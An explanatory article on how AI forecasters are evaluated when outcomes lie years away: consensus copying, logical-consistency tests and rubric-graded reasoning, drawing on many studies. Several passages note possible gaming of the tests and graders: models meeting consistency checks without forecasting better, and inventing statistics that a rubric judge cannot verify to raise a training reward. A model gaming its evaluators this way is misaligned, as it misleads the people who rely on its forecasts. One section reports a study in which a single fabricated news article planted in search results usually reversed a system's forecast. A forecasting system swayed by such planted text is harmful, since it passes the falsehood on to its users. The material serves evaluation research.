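Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in existing text. When an article gives the chance of some event by 2040, the figure usually comes from a survey, a market or a well-known commentator. A model that has learned the figure predicts the article's words better, whether or not the figure is right. Later training may strengthen a model's tendency to repeat such figures, because people who rate its answers cannot check a forecast about 2040 and may prefer one that matches expert opinion. Scoring forecasts against real outcomes also encourages copying the consensus when it is accurate.

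A model that can search the web can look up the consensus instead of remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question on the forecasting site Manifold about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023. A model that has read the page can return the crowd's probability, which would make comparing the model with the crowd circular.

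### When the copier gets the better score

Suppose an event has a true probability of 30%, but the consensus is 10%. One model copies the consensus, while another does good research and forecasts 30%. The table gives their Brier scores against the consensus and their expected Brier scores against the real outcome. The last column gives the expected scores if the consensus were right.

| Forecast | Against the consensus | Against the outcome, true chance 30% | Against the outcome, true chance 10% |
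|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (copier) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 30% (dissenter) | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

Scoring against the consensus gives the model that copies it a perfect 0 and ranks the informed dissenter lower. Scoring against the real outcome would, on average, reverse that ranking. If the true chance is instead 10%, the dissenter should rank second, but its score against the consensus is still 0.04.

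*From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 fairly small models on forecasting companies' earnings for the next quarter. In one version, the models saw the analysts' average forecast and gave their own figure. In the other, they could only adjust the analysts' average, with instructions to stay close to it unless the company's report gave strong reason not to. In the second version, 59.5% of the models' forecasts fell within the range of the analysts' forecasts, up from 41.1% in the first.

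The forecasts looked more professional but were no more accurate. The models beat the median analyst about as often as before and beat the best analyst 7.4 percentage points less often. Their average error in earnings per share also rose by 10.8. The models could adjust the average by at most 3, so a few extreme cases probably account for much of this rise. Anyone who scored the forecasts by their closeness to the analysts, instead of waiting for the results, would still have preferred the wrong version.

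The consensus is often the best forecast available. *AIA Forecaster* reports that the market price alone had a Brier score of 0.096 on 76 market questions from ForecastBench. The best AI system in the benchmark's original study had that price in its prompt and scored 0.109, so it would have done better by returning the price unchanged. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) calls the price the most powerful single input for such questions.

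When prices are this good, closeness to them can serve as a rough measure of skill. The AIA researchers scored two versions of their system against current prices on 1,750 open markets. The version with web search scored 0.052, and the version without it scored 0.091. Scoring against real outcomes on 64 markets that closed soon afterwards gave the same ranking, with 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. But a program that returned the market price would have beaten both versions on the open markets with a score of 0. On the closed markets it would have scored 0.111, about the same as the version with search. Such a program is accurate, but it gives no new information to a user who can already see the price.

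### Taking the price away

ForecastBench runs two kinds of entry on its market questions. Baseline entries get neither the market price nor any tools, while tournament entries can use both. Several models that received the price, including GPT-4.5, largely copied it. Bastani and colleagues found that the best Brier score on market questions improved by 0.015 a year among models that received the price and by 0.036 a year among models that did not. The models without the price had more room to improve, but copying probably also hid some of the progress among those that had it.

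The AIA researchers ran all four combinations of search and price on the 76 market questions. The table gives the Brier score for each. The price alone scored 0.096.

| Version | Without the price | With the price |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Web search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

Without search, the model did worse than the market price even when it could see the price. With search, it beat the price without being shown it, which it could not have done by copying it. However, 76 questions is a small sample, and the researchers blocked only the websites of the largest prediction markets, so the model could still have found betting odds quoted in news articles.

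These comparisons of accuracy need outcomes, but researchers can also measure how much a model's answers change when they stop showing it the consensus, even for a question about 2040. A large change shows that the model depends on the consensus, but a small one is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned the consensus in training and may still repeat it. For market questions, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* uses the price on the day each model's training data ended, which is roughly the latest price the model could have memorised. If a model's forecasts stay close to that price while the market moves on, memory is a likely explanation.

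### Are the departures worth following?

Once outcomes are known, a regression can show whether a model adds anything to the consensus. The AIA researchers looked for the weight w that gives the most accurate combined forecast in

combined forecast = price + w × (model's forecast − price).

If w is 0, the model's departures from the price are useless, and if w is 1, people should ignore the price and use the model. A model that copies the price exactly has no departures to evaluate.

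This regression gives the system a weight of about one third on heavily traded markets, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.47. If the price is 40% and the system's forecast is 64%, the combined forecast is about 48%. The system's forecasts contained information that the price did not reflect, but they differed from the price by about three times too much. On the 76 ForecastBench questions, where the market was weaker, the best weight was much higher, at 0.87, with an interval from 0.42 to 1.00.

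Paleka and colleagues propose building this comparison into benchmarks by showing every model the crowd's forecast and scoring each model only on its edge over the crowd. A model that copies the crowd scores zero. In the example above, the informed dissenter has an expected edge of 0.25 − 0.21 = 0.04.

A model can also lose by departing too boldly. Suppose the outcome is a number that differs from the consensus by s, and a model departs from the consensus by d. The departure reduces the squared error by

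s² − (s − d)² = 2sd − d²,

which is positive only if the model moves in the right direction and by less than twice the distance. If every departure has size d and every surprise has size s, the model must get the direction right in more than 1/2 + d/(4s) of cases.

In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents estimate 16 US economic indicators, such as inflation and housing starts, shortly before their official release, and compared the estimates with the median of Bloomberg's survey of economists. In July and August 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates differed from the economists' median by an average of 0.97, on a scale where the actual surprises averaged 0.62. By the rough formula, it needed to get the direction right 89% of the time, but it did so only 38% of the time.

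A team of agents built on the same model made smaller departures, averaging 0.26, and got the direction right 54% of the time. The formula would require about 60%, but the team still slightly beat the economists on the study's own score. This score compares the predicted surprises with the stock market's reaction and gives more weight to the indicators that usually move the market. The team may have been right on the indicators with the most weight, but with only two months of releases, the result could easily be luck.

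A model's departures from the consensus may also be more useful on some questions than on others. In *TimeSeek*, models came closest to matching the market's accuracy when the price was near 50% and fell furthest short when it was near 0% or 100%. If the same holds over long horizons, a model that gives 30% when everyone else gives 3% needs especially good reasons. But nobody can yet run the regression on questions about 2040, and a weight for the model's departures estimated from heavily traded markets may be too low where the consensus has never been checked against outcomes.

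### Questions without a published view

A model can't repeat the consensus when nobody has published a forecast, as with the questions about the strategy game Freeciv. ForecastBench's questions about data series are close to this case because no market trades on them. In October 2025, OpenAI's o3 did best among AI models on the data series, while GPT-4.5 led on the market questions.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* includes some prediction markets that had received no bets when a model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised a price for them. Researchers could compare the model's accuracy on these new markets with its accuracy on older ones. If it does much worse on the new markets, and human forecasters do not, it has probably been relying on remembered prices.

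Researchers can also hide what a question is about. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B read companies' quarterly reports and financial rankings and predict which shares would do best. They then replaced names, dates and years with placeholders so the model could not easily recall what people had written about each company. The average rank correlation between its predictions and the shares' returns on the day fell only from 0.076 to 0.072. When the researchers also gave it another company's rankings, the correlation fell to 0.049. The model was evidently using the information it was given, although all three correlations are weak and a distinctive report may still reveal the company.

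Even without the outcomes needed to measure accuracy this way, researchers can check whether the forecast changes. For the question about respiratory infections, they could describe the group of diseases without naming it, along with the state of the vaccines and the size of the budget. If the model's answer then rises from 7% to 25%, published pessimism about colds may have held down the original forecast. The description might also have left out a good reason for pessimism, so the researchers would have to check what else they removed along with the name.

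### Planting a false consensus

Researchers can also invent a consensus and see whether the model follows it. They might tell a model in one run that vaccine researchers put the chance of halving infections at 2%, and in another run that they put it at 40%. If the model answers 6% in the first run and 25% in the second, its forecast has moved by half as much as the planted figure:

(25 − 6) / (40 − 2) = 0.5.

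A model that only copied the survey would score 1, and one that ignored it would score 0. The test doesn't depend on the outcome, so it works at any horizon.

But a good forecaster would not score 0, because a survey of experts is evidence. The test therefore needs a second version with a plainly worthless planted number, such as one drawn at random. Models seem to do badly on this version. *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) reports pass rates of only 8% to 18% on scenarios that test whether a model can disregard an arbitrary number. Such numbers influenced the models even when the scenario made clear that the numbers were uninformative.

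In the largest recent experiment, researchers planted false news instead of a false consensus. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) describes adding one fabricated article to the search results of a forecasting system, tested with four models on 308 prediction-market questions. When the system's original forecast disagreed with the article, the new forecast moved to the article's side 74% of the time. The rate was between 73% and 77% for all four models and reached 88% on political questions. A genuine article in the same position changed the forecast's direction in 17% of cases.

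The two kinds of article are not fully comparable, since a genuine article need not contradict the forecast. Accepting a news report is also more sensible than adopting a stranger's probability. Still, a single document usually overturned the forecast, which suggests that the system did little to weigh that document against everything else it had found. An article that confidently reported a false consensus might have a similar effect, but researchers would need to test this separately.

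Researchers could adapt the design of *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts* (2026). The paper keeps a company's reported earnings fixed and changes only the consensus stated in the prompt, so the same earnings become either a positive surprise or a disappointment. It separately reverses recent price movements and the tone of the commentary to measure the effect of each. A model should respond to the consensus in that setting, because share prices react to surprises. A strong response would be harder to justify on a question such as whether infections will halve by 2040, because the outcome depends much less on what a survey predicted.

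### Forecasts and surveys the model may have read

Zhao and colleagues looked for signs of copying without using the outcomes. They compared the hourly estimates of four AI agents with Bloomberg's survey and with forecasts from regional branches of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. An agent that copies a published forecast should move closer to it as the release approaches, but these agents did not do so steadily. Their estimates were typically about 0.49 standard deviations from Bloomberg's median two weeks before a release and 0.42 at the last estimate, where one standard deviation is the usual size of a surprise.

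A copier should also change its estimate when the published forecast changes. For inflation and economic growth, the typical correlation between the agents' daily changes and those of the published forecasts had an absolute value of only 0.11, and half of the correlations were negative. Zhao and colleagues would expect a correlation of 0.8 or more from a copier. GPT-5's largest revisions did not cluster around the Federal Reserve's updates either. For inflation, they were ten percentage points less likely to fall within a day of an update than its revisions in general.

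This is good evidence that the agents were not tracking these particular forecasts, but it does not show that they ignored the consensus altogether. Bloomberg's survey is available only to paying subscribers, but other websites publish similar figures, and about 5% of the sources GPT-5 cited in a later sample came from two of them. An agent that combined several such figures and added some random variation could pass all three tests. Zhao and colleagues could also compare the figure GPT-5 calculated with the one it reported in 604 cases from the later sample, and the two differed in 69.5% of them. GPT-5 usually gave a reason for the change, but the adjustment could reflect either good judgement or a drift towards a familiar number.

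These tests also do not measure accuracy. From November 2025 to March 2026, GPT-5 was about as good as Bloomberg's economists on the study's main score, and the other three agents were somewhat worse.

A model can also match forecasters' accuracy because it has the same information. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) had GPT-4o answer 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, covering 2013 to 2025. The model played 2,368 economic experts and received the bank's latest press release and recent economic data. Its median forecasts were about as accurate as the human panel's. It could have memorized the survey results or the outcomes for the 44 rounds before its training data ended. Memorization cannot explain why it remained competitive in the six later rounds, but the press releases could still have given it the bank's expectations.

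Its answers varied much less than the human panel's. For inflation in the following year, the typical standard deviation was 0.24 percentage points among the economists and 0.04 among the simulated experts. For long-term inflation, the figures were 0.21 and 0.009, so nearly all the simulated experts gave the same number, presumably one close to the bank's 2% target. A model can therefore match the middle of an expert survey while reproducing almost none of the disagreement, from which a reader might have learned that the consensus was weak.

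None of these studies compares models' forecasts with surveys on AI timelines, where there is especially little reason to trust the consensus. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that experts have no track record on this question. It also cites limited evidence that forecasters tend to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they make the forecast.

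An inconsistency in these surveys would make a useful test of whether a model is repeating the consensus. Researchers give substantially different dates for the "full automation" of work and for machines that outperform people at every task, though the two should arrive at fairly similar times. If a model gives both of the survey's dates, it has probably learned them from the survey, because little in the world would explain so large a gap. If it gives one date for both questions, its answer must differ from at least one of the survey's, but it could still be less accurate than both.

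## Tests of logical consistency

Researchers can test an AI forecaster by asking it several related questions and checking whether its probabilities are compatible. A similar comparison shows that the two dates in the AI surveys are hard to reconcile. The test needs neither an outcome nor another forecaster, so it works as well for questions about 2050 as for questions about next month.

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a vaccine against common colds will be approved by 2035, and a 50% chance that, if that happens, respiratory infections will halve by 2040. The chance of both must then be 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. If the model answers 40% when asked about both in a separate conversation, at least one of its three answers is wrong.

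### Turning a contradiction into a profit

A trader could make money from this contradiction if the model bought and sold contracts that pay $1 when an event happens, at prices equal to its probabilities. The model would refund the price of the "B if A" contract if A didn't happen. The trader would sell one contract on A and B both happening, and buy one on "B if A" and half a contract on A.

| Trade | Both happen | Only A happens | A does not happen |
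|---|---|---|---|
| Sell "A and B" for $0.40 | −$0.60 | +$0.40 | +$0.40 |
| Buy "B if A" for $0.50 | +$0.50 | −$0.50 | 0 |
| Buy half of "A" for $0.30 | +$0.20 | +$0.20 | −$0.30 |
| Total | +$0.10 | +$0.10 | +$0.10 |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that wins whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that a Dutch book exists exactly when the probabilities contradict each other.

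At fixed prices the trader could repeat these trades without limit, so the total profit would not measure the size of the contradiction. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, therefore imagine a market whose prices move as the trader trades. It pays by the same logarithmic formula as Srinivasan and colleagues' market, but with the real outcome in place of the final forecast. The measure of inconsistency is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. If a, b and c are the probabilities of A, of B given A, and of both, the guaranteed profit is

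−2 log(√(abc) + √((1 − ab)(1 − c))).

In the example this comes to 0.011. The trader earns it by moving the three prices to 62.8%, 55.5% and 34.8%, which fit together.

Paleka and colleagues count a guaranteed profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. A forecaster who gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite only just fails, because a trader could make about 0.01 from those forecasts. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. A forecaster who gives 89% to an event and 1% to its opposite is also ten points away from a total of 100%, but the guaranteed profit is 0.057. Paleka and colleagues also use a "frequentist" measure, which compares the contradiction with the random error expected from a forecaster who estimates probabilities by counting simulated outcomes.

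### The 2024 study

Paleka and colleagues tested whether more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. They used 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that language models had generated from news articles. All resolved between May and August 2024, after the tested models' training data ended. GPT-4o combined these questions into logically related sets. A language model rated how relevant the questions were to each other, to avoid odd combinations such as SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice harvest. Another check removed sets with faulty logic.

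The forecasters used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, o1-mini and o1-preview, some both with and without written reasoning. Most forecasters answered 5,000 sets, one question at a time. The table lists the ten checks and, for each, the correlation between the trader's profit and the forecasters' Brier scores. A positive correlation means more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

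| Check | Requirement | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same probability for two wordings of a question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is at most P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
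| Or | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

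The two conditional checks did best on both sets of questions, possibly because they are hard to pass without thinking. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks, but fails the conditional check, which would require 25% for both events happening. With the frequentist measure, the correlations for all ten checks rose to 0.85 and 0.66.

Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested a limited selection of forecasters, so the pattern may not hold for future ones. They list only 15, several of which share a model, and they left out any that did worse than always predicting 50%. Even with 15 independent forecasters, a correlation of 0.62 would have a 95% interval from about 0.16 to 0.86.

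They also point out that better models may simply be better at both tasks. Error rates on MMLU, a general test of academic knowledge, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores on the two sets of questions. The trader's profit over all ten checks had only slightly stronger correlations, even though MMLU doesn't test forecasting. Paleka and colleagues found in their later paper on pitfalls that questions generated from news articles often contain shortcuts to the answer, so a good Brier score on the news questions may not reflect forecasting skill.

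The study also includes 900 questions that resolve by the start of 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. Paleka and colleagues turned them into 3,000 sets of related questions but tested only one forecaster, based on GPT-4o. It failed 49% of the negation checks and 66% of the conditional ones. They call consistency scores the best available proxy for long-range skill, with many caveats. Because they tested only one forecaster, their results cannot show whether consistency predicts accuracy at this range, even once the answers are known. Researchers could still put the questions to a range of newer models and compare consistency with accuracy in 2028, although the horizon would now be little more than a year.

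### Newer models

There seems to be no published rerun of the ten checks on newer models, but two studies from autumn 2026 test similar properties. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave 15 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, sixty days of an unnamed share's returns. They then asked, in separate conversations, how likely the next day's return was to fall in each of several ranges and combinations of ranges. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave 40% and 38.3% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.7% to the two combined.

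The measure of inconsistency is the profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked. It ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, and its rank correlation with the Brier score was 0.91. The correlation may be this high because the next day's return is hard to predict. When no model can predict the outcome well, the models differ mainly in how far their forecasts are from the historical frequencies, and deviating by different amounts on related questions creates both contradictions and errors. Consistency may predict accuracy less well on questions where research matters. The training data of several models may also include the outcomes, which would affect their Brier scores.

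Consistency also depended on the wording of the prompt. Adding the remark "my gut says the probability is around 70%" made GPT-OSS-120B much less consistent. The remark may have pulled the model towards 70% both for an event and for its opposite. A consistency check could therefore help detect when a model is swayed by a number suggested in the prompt.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on fictional cases with known probabilities. In one case, several newspapers report on whether a textile plant will close. A model has to estimate the chance of closure, the chance that one of the newspapers is careful, and the chance of closure if that newspaper is careful or careless. The correct answers satisfy

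0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

The expected-evidence check, which had little connection with accuracy in 2024, compares a model's direct answer with the one implied by its other answers. On average, the two differed by only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Within each of the seven models, larger differences went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Across the models, the averages Potash reports give a rank correlation of about 0.85 between inconsistency and error.

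Part of this correlation is automatic, as Potash notes, because two different answers to the same question can't both be right. The cases also provide all the evidence a model needs, unlike a real forecasting question. The correlation has held up with newer models in two narrow settings, but neither shows that consistency identifies good forecasters of politics or technology.

### Consistent but wrong

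A forecaster can pass every consistency check and still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. The same can happen with more reasonable numbers. Suppose one model gives a 20% chance that a cold vaccine wins approval, a 30% chance that infections halve if it is approved, and a 1.25% chance that they halve if it isn't. Another model gives 40%, 47% and 2% for the same three questions. Both models are consistent, but the first implies a 7% chance that infections halve and the second implies 20%, so they can't both be right.

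A model can also pass the test by copying the consensus. Prices in an active prediction market tend to be consistent with each other because traders profit from any mismatch, so a model that copies them will look consistent too. A model that copied both dates from the AI surveys would be more likely to fail.

Removing contradictions doesn't reliably make forecasts more accurate either. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks GPT-4o-mini related questions and replaces its answers with the trader's final prices. When they applied the negation check four times, the failure rate on that check fell from 43% to 9%, but failures on the conditional check rose from 88% to 96% and the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. Applying the paraphrase check instead improved the Brier score to 0.175.

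Andrews's earlier paper, *Revealed Rationality* (2026), describes the trader's profit as a guaranteed improvement in forecasting performance. The guarantee covers the total logarithmic score for all the related questions, not the score for each one. In the vaccine example, correcting the contradiction improves the total by 0.011 whatever happens. If both events happen, the scores for A and for B given A improve by a combined 0.149, but the score for the forecast that both happen worsens by 0.138.

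Developers could also train a model to be consistent. *Revealed Rationality* cites several studies in which training reduced contradictions, and Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the trader's profit as a training signal. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting better. They suggest having a second model look for new checks that the first is likely to fail.

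A model can easily give consistent answers when one prompt contains all the questions. Asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 ranges and combinations in a single prompt removed nearly all its contradictions. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which asks models ForecastBench questions both separately and together, therefore treats the joint version as the weaker test. Testers should ask the questions separately, because consistent answers to a joint prompt may show only that the model can do arithmetic.

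### What a failed test shows

The true probabilities of related events are always consistent with each other, so a forecaster that gives inconsistent probabilities must have at least one of them wrong, however distant the outcome. The inconsistency also implies a minimum error. In the vaccine example, no consistent set of probabilities is within 4.6 percentage points of all three answers, so at least one answer is off by more than that.

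Andrews and Sarkar's measure, the profit per dollar staked, gives this minimum directly. It is the smallest amount such that moving each probability by no more than that amount can make the whole set consistent. For Mistral Small 3.2, the largest error among the 14 probabilities must therefore average at least 20 percentage points. Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single day's return ten years ahead, and the measure came to 0.0077. This proves only that the largest error averages at least 0.77 percentage points, which is little reason to reject a forecaster. The real errors could be far larger, since the test sets no upper limit.

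Before blaming the model for a contradiction, testers should check that the questions are related in the way they intended. Paleka and colleagues note that detailed resolution criteria for combined events are hard to write, and a small mismatch can create an apparent contradiction. Testers should also repeat the questions in different words to see which contradictions persist. Potash found that GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were equally inconsistent on average, but more of Gemini's contradictions persisted when the wording changed, so averaging several answers would help more with GLM's contradictions than with Gemini's.

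A contradiction also doesn't show which answer is wrong. When Gemini's answers contradicted each other badly, its direct answer was usually further from the truth than the answer implied by its others, while for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro the direct answer was usually closer. A funder who finds that a model's forecasts about vaccines are inconsistent with its 7% forecast for halving infections has good reason to distrust the forecasts as a whole, but the 7% may still be the most accurate of them.

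## Grading the reasoning behind a forecast

When a model's forecasts contradict each other, its written reasoning may show where it went wrong. Suppose it based its 7% forecast for halving respiratory infections on a misread vaccine trial, or never mentioned how often similar health campaigns have succeeded. A reader can notice either problem without waiting for 2040. A grader can check whether the evidence is real and relevant, whether the forecast starts from a base rate (how often similar things happen), whether it considers other ways events could go, and whether new evidence moved the probability by a sensible amount.

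Grading the reasoning helps only if forecasts with highly rated reasoning also tend to be more accurate. Researchers first tested this on people, using questions that had resolved.

### What people's rationales reveal

*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) studied 55,099 forecasts by 2,284 people on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. It compared the 500 most accurate forecasters with the 500 least accurate. The more accurate group wrote explanations that were about 50% longer, expressed more uncertainty, quoted outside sources more often and referred more to the past. A program given only the text could tell the two groups apart about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

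When the programs ranked people by the written explanation in their first forecast, about 70% of the top 50 belonged to the more accurate half. Ranking people by the Brier score of that forecast gave 64%, and that score can't be calculated until the outcome is known.

But some of these cues depend on the setting. Zong and colleagues also studied stock analysts' notes on company earnings, and found that the more accurate notes expressed less uncertainty. This doesn't contradict the forecasting site result, because that comparison was between people and this one was between forecasts by the same analyst. But a grader who rewarded expressions of doubt would have done well on the forecasting site and badly on the analysts' notes.

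Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, looked in particular at whether forecasters used a comparison class (a set of similar past cases) and whether they weighed arguments that point in different directions. Asked whether North Korea would launch a missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster used a comparison class by noting that the last such launch had been in 2017, while another wrote instead about Kim Jong Un's need for attention. Among 485 paid online workers, using a comparison class had a correlation of 0.18 with accuracy, and weighing opposing arguments had a correlation of 0.20. In four years of data from the Good Judgment Project, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.28.

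The same data include an experiment in which some forecasters expected to be graded on how well their rationales followed the project's training guidelines. They wrote about 21 more words per rationale, and their use of comparison classes rose about as much as it did among people who received training. But their accuracy improved less than half as much as it did with training.

### Language models as graders

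A language model can look for many more patterns in reasoning than these earlier programs could. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score 55,463 rationales from the Good Judgment Project, giving each a 0, 1 or 2 on 60 patterns such as statistical reasoning and extreme confidence. A statistical model fitted to the outcomes then combined the scores into one grade.

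The grade correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with forecasters' accuracy over a season. The first figure is lower largely because single outcomes are noisy. On a separate set of forecasts, collected after GPT-4o's training data ended, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.46, so memorized outcomes alone do not explain the results.

The grades were more useful for identifying bad forecasts than for picking out the best. The researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by grade. Brier scores in the lowest group averaged 0.13 worse than the crowd's. In the third-lowest group the gap was 0.04, and the six groups above it differed little. A weak rationale is therefore a reason to distrust a forecast, but an excellent one is only slightly more reassuring than an ordinary one.

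Forecasters' past accuracy predicted their accuracy in the next season better than their rationales did, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.55. Forecasters have no such record on long-range questions, which makes grading their rationales attractive, but the weights used for grading also come from questions that were open for weeks or months. For single forecasts, one of the largest positive weights went to a pattern called "Inevitable or Impossible". Treating events as practically impossible may be another habit that helps only on short-range questions.

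Other forecasters rated 5,190 rationales for usefulness, and their ratings were less correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts than GPT-4o's grades were (0.07 against 0.23). The raters also preferred long rationales, with a correlation of 0.62 between rating and length, although length had almost nothing to do with the accuracy of single forecasts. The comparison is a little unfair to the raters because GPT-4o saw the probabilities and they didn't, so it could detect overconfidence or a number that didn't fit the text. On the separate set of forecasts, people's ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts about as well as the model's grades did, but they were worse at predicting the accuracy of forecasters.

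These results make it harder to interpret a common check on AI judges, comparing their grades with people's. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a model graded forecasting rationales on a five-point scale, and its marks for 170 events differed from those of human raters by only 0.42 points on average. *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025) validated its judges of forecast explanations against majority votes by people on 60 items. Such agreement shows that a model can replace human graders, but not that the model or the humans can recognise an accurate forecast.

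### Training a forecaster on its reasoning

Developers can also use the grades as a training signal. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes the general method, in which a judge model scores each response against a checklist and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) applied this method to forecasting in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* and called the resulting models DeepForecaster.

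They started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, and gave it web search and a notebook. After each stretch of research, the model writes down its current probabilities, its evidence, what it has searched for and what it still has to do. The program then deletes the raw search results, and the model continues from the notebook. Another model, GLM-5.2, grades each stretch separately on five dimensions.

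| Dimension | What the judge checks |
|---|---|
| Search | Searches look for facts that could change the forecast, and stop when they bring nothing new |
| Evidence | Sources are reliable, current and relevant, and repeated reports do not count as independent |
| Inference | Facts are kept apart from assumptions, and the main competing scenario gets a hearing |
| Probability | The number has a sound basis, and changes are in proportion to the new evidence |
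| History | The notebook records evidence, conflicts and probabilities without distortion |

The judge scores each of the five dimensions on three items, giving each item 0, 1 or 2 marks. The reward is the total number of marks divided by the maximum of 30, so a stretch with 22 marks gets 0.73. If the judge finds a serious violation, such as a fabricated fact, a distorted notebook or a drift to a different question, the reward is −1 regardless of the other marks.

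This is a heavy penalty. Suppose an invented statistic would raise the reward from 0.7 to 0.8 if it went unnoticed. Inventing it raises the expected reward only if the judge catches fewer than one such invention in 18. But in the later stretches, the judge can't check claims against the earlier search results because the program has deleted them, and the judge is instructed not to infer fabrication from their absence.

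Chai and colleagues trained the model without using outcomes. They first taught it by imitation, using research on 1,646 questions. GLM-5.2 removed runs with fabricated facts or confused dates, regardless of whether the forecast had turned out right. The researchers then trained the model with the rubric on 680 further questions, which resolved only after training. For this they used two standard algorithms, PPO and GRPO. PPO learns to predict the reward and reinforces whatever does better than predicted, while GRPO compares four attempts at the same question. Developers could use the same procedure on questions about 2040.

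The table gives the Brier scores on 229 ForecastBench questions and on 126 questions from the prediction market Polymarket.

| Version | ForecastBench | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, without notebook | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Untrained, with notebook | – | 0.193 |
| After imitation | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| After rubric training, PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| After rubric training, GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
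| GPT-5.5, without notebook | 0.184 | 0.205 |
| Market price | – | 0.134 |

Rubric training accounts for most of the improvement on ForecastBench, but on the Polymarket questions most of the improvement came from the earlier steps. There, the notebook improved the score by 0.028 and imitation by another 0.031, while rubric training improved it by 0.015 with PPO and 0.002 with GRPO.

The test sets are small for measuring differences of this size. If two versions' squared errors typically differ by 0.2 on a question, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.013 on 229 independent questions and 0.018 on 126. By this rough measure, PPO's gain of 0.041 on ForecastBench is unlikely to be due to chance, but the other three gains from rubric training could be. Questions from the same two weeks are also not fully independent.

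When Chai and colleagues used the rubric without the notebook, giving one grade for the whole run, PPO barely changed the ForecastBench score (0.197) and made the Polymarket forecasts worse, while GRPO improved both. PPO therefore outperformed GRPO only with the notebook. The paper's explanation, that grading each stretch gives more detailed feedback, doesn't account for this reversal. The researchers also didn't train a version on real outcomes, so the study can't show whether rubric training works better than that usual method.

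All the questions resolved soon. The Polymarket questions resolved the day after the forecast, and the ForecastBench scores cover questions that had resolved within about two and a half weeks.

### Faulty reasoning, right answers

Chai and colleagues examined 150 runs by leading AI agents on 30 Polymarket questions and checked the reasoning errors by hand. The agents overstated evidence, for example, or changed their probabilities without sufficient support. Runs with such errors picked the right outcome about as often as runs without them. The researchers conclude that outcomes cannot reveal bad reasoning, and they use this to justify grading the reasoning itself. But the finding seems to undermine their case, because if bad reasoning doesn't make forecasts less accurate, it's unclear why training against it should make them more accurate.

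Part of the answer is that counting correct picks ignores how confident each forecast was. Suppose an event has a true chance of 80%. A careful agent says 80%, while a careless one overstates the evidence and says 97%. Both pick "yes", so both are right 80% of the time, but the careful agent's expected Brier score is 0.16 and the careless one's is 0.189 (lower is better). The training results fit this explanation. On the Polymarket questions, PPO left the share of correct picks almost unchanged (77.0%, against 77.8% after imitation alone) but improved the Brier score. All 26 of the PPO model's forecasts with more than 90% confidence were right.

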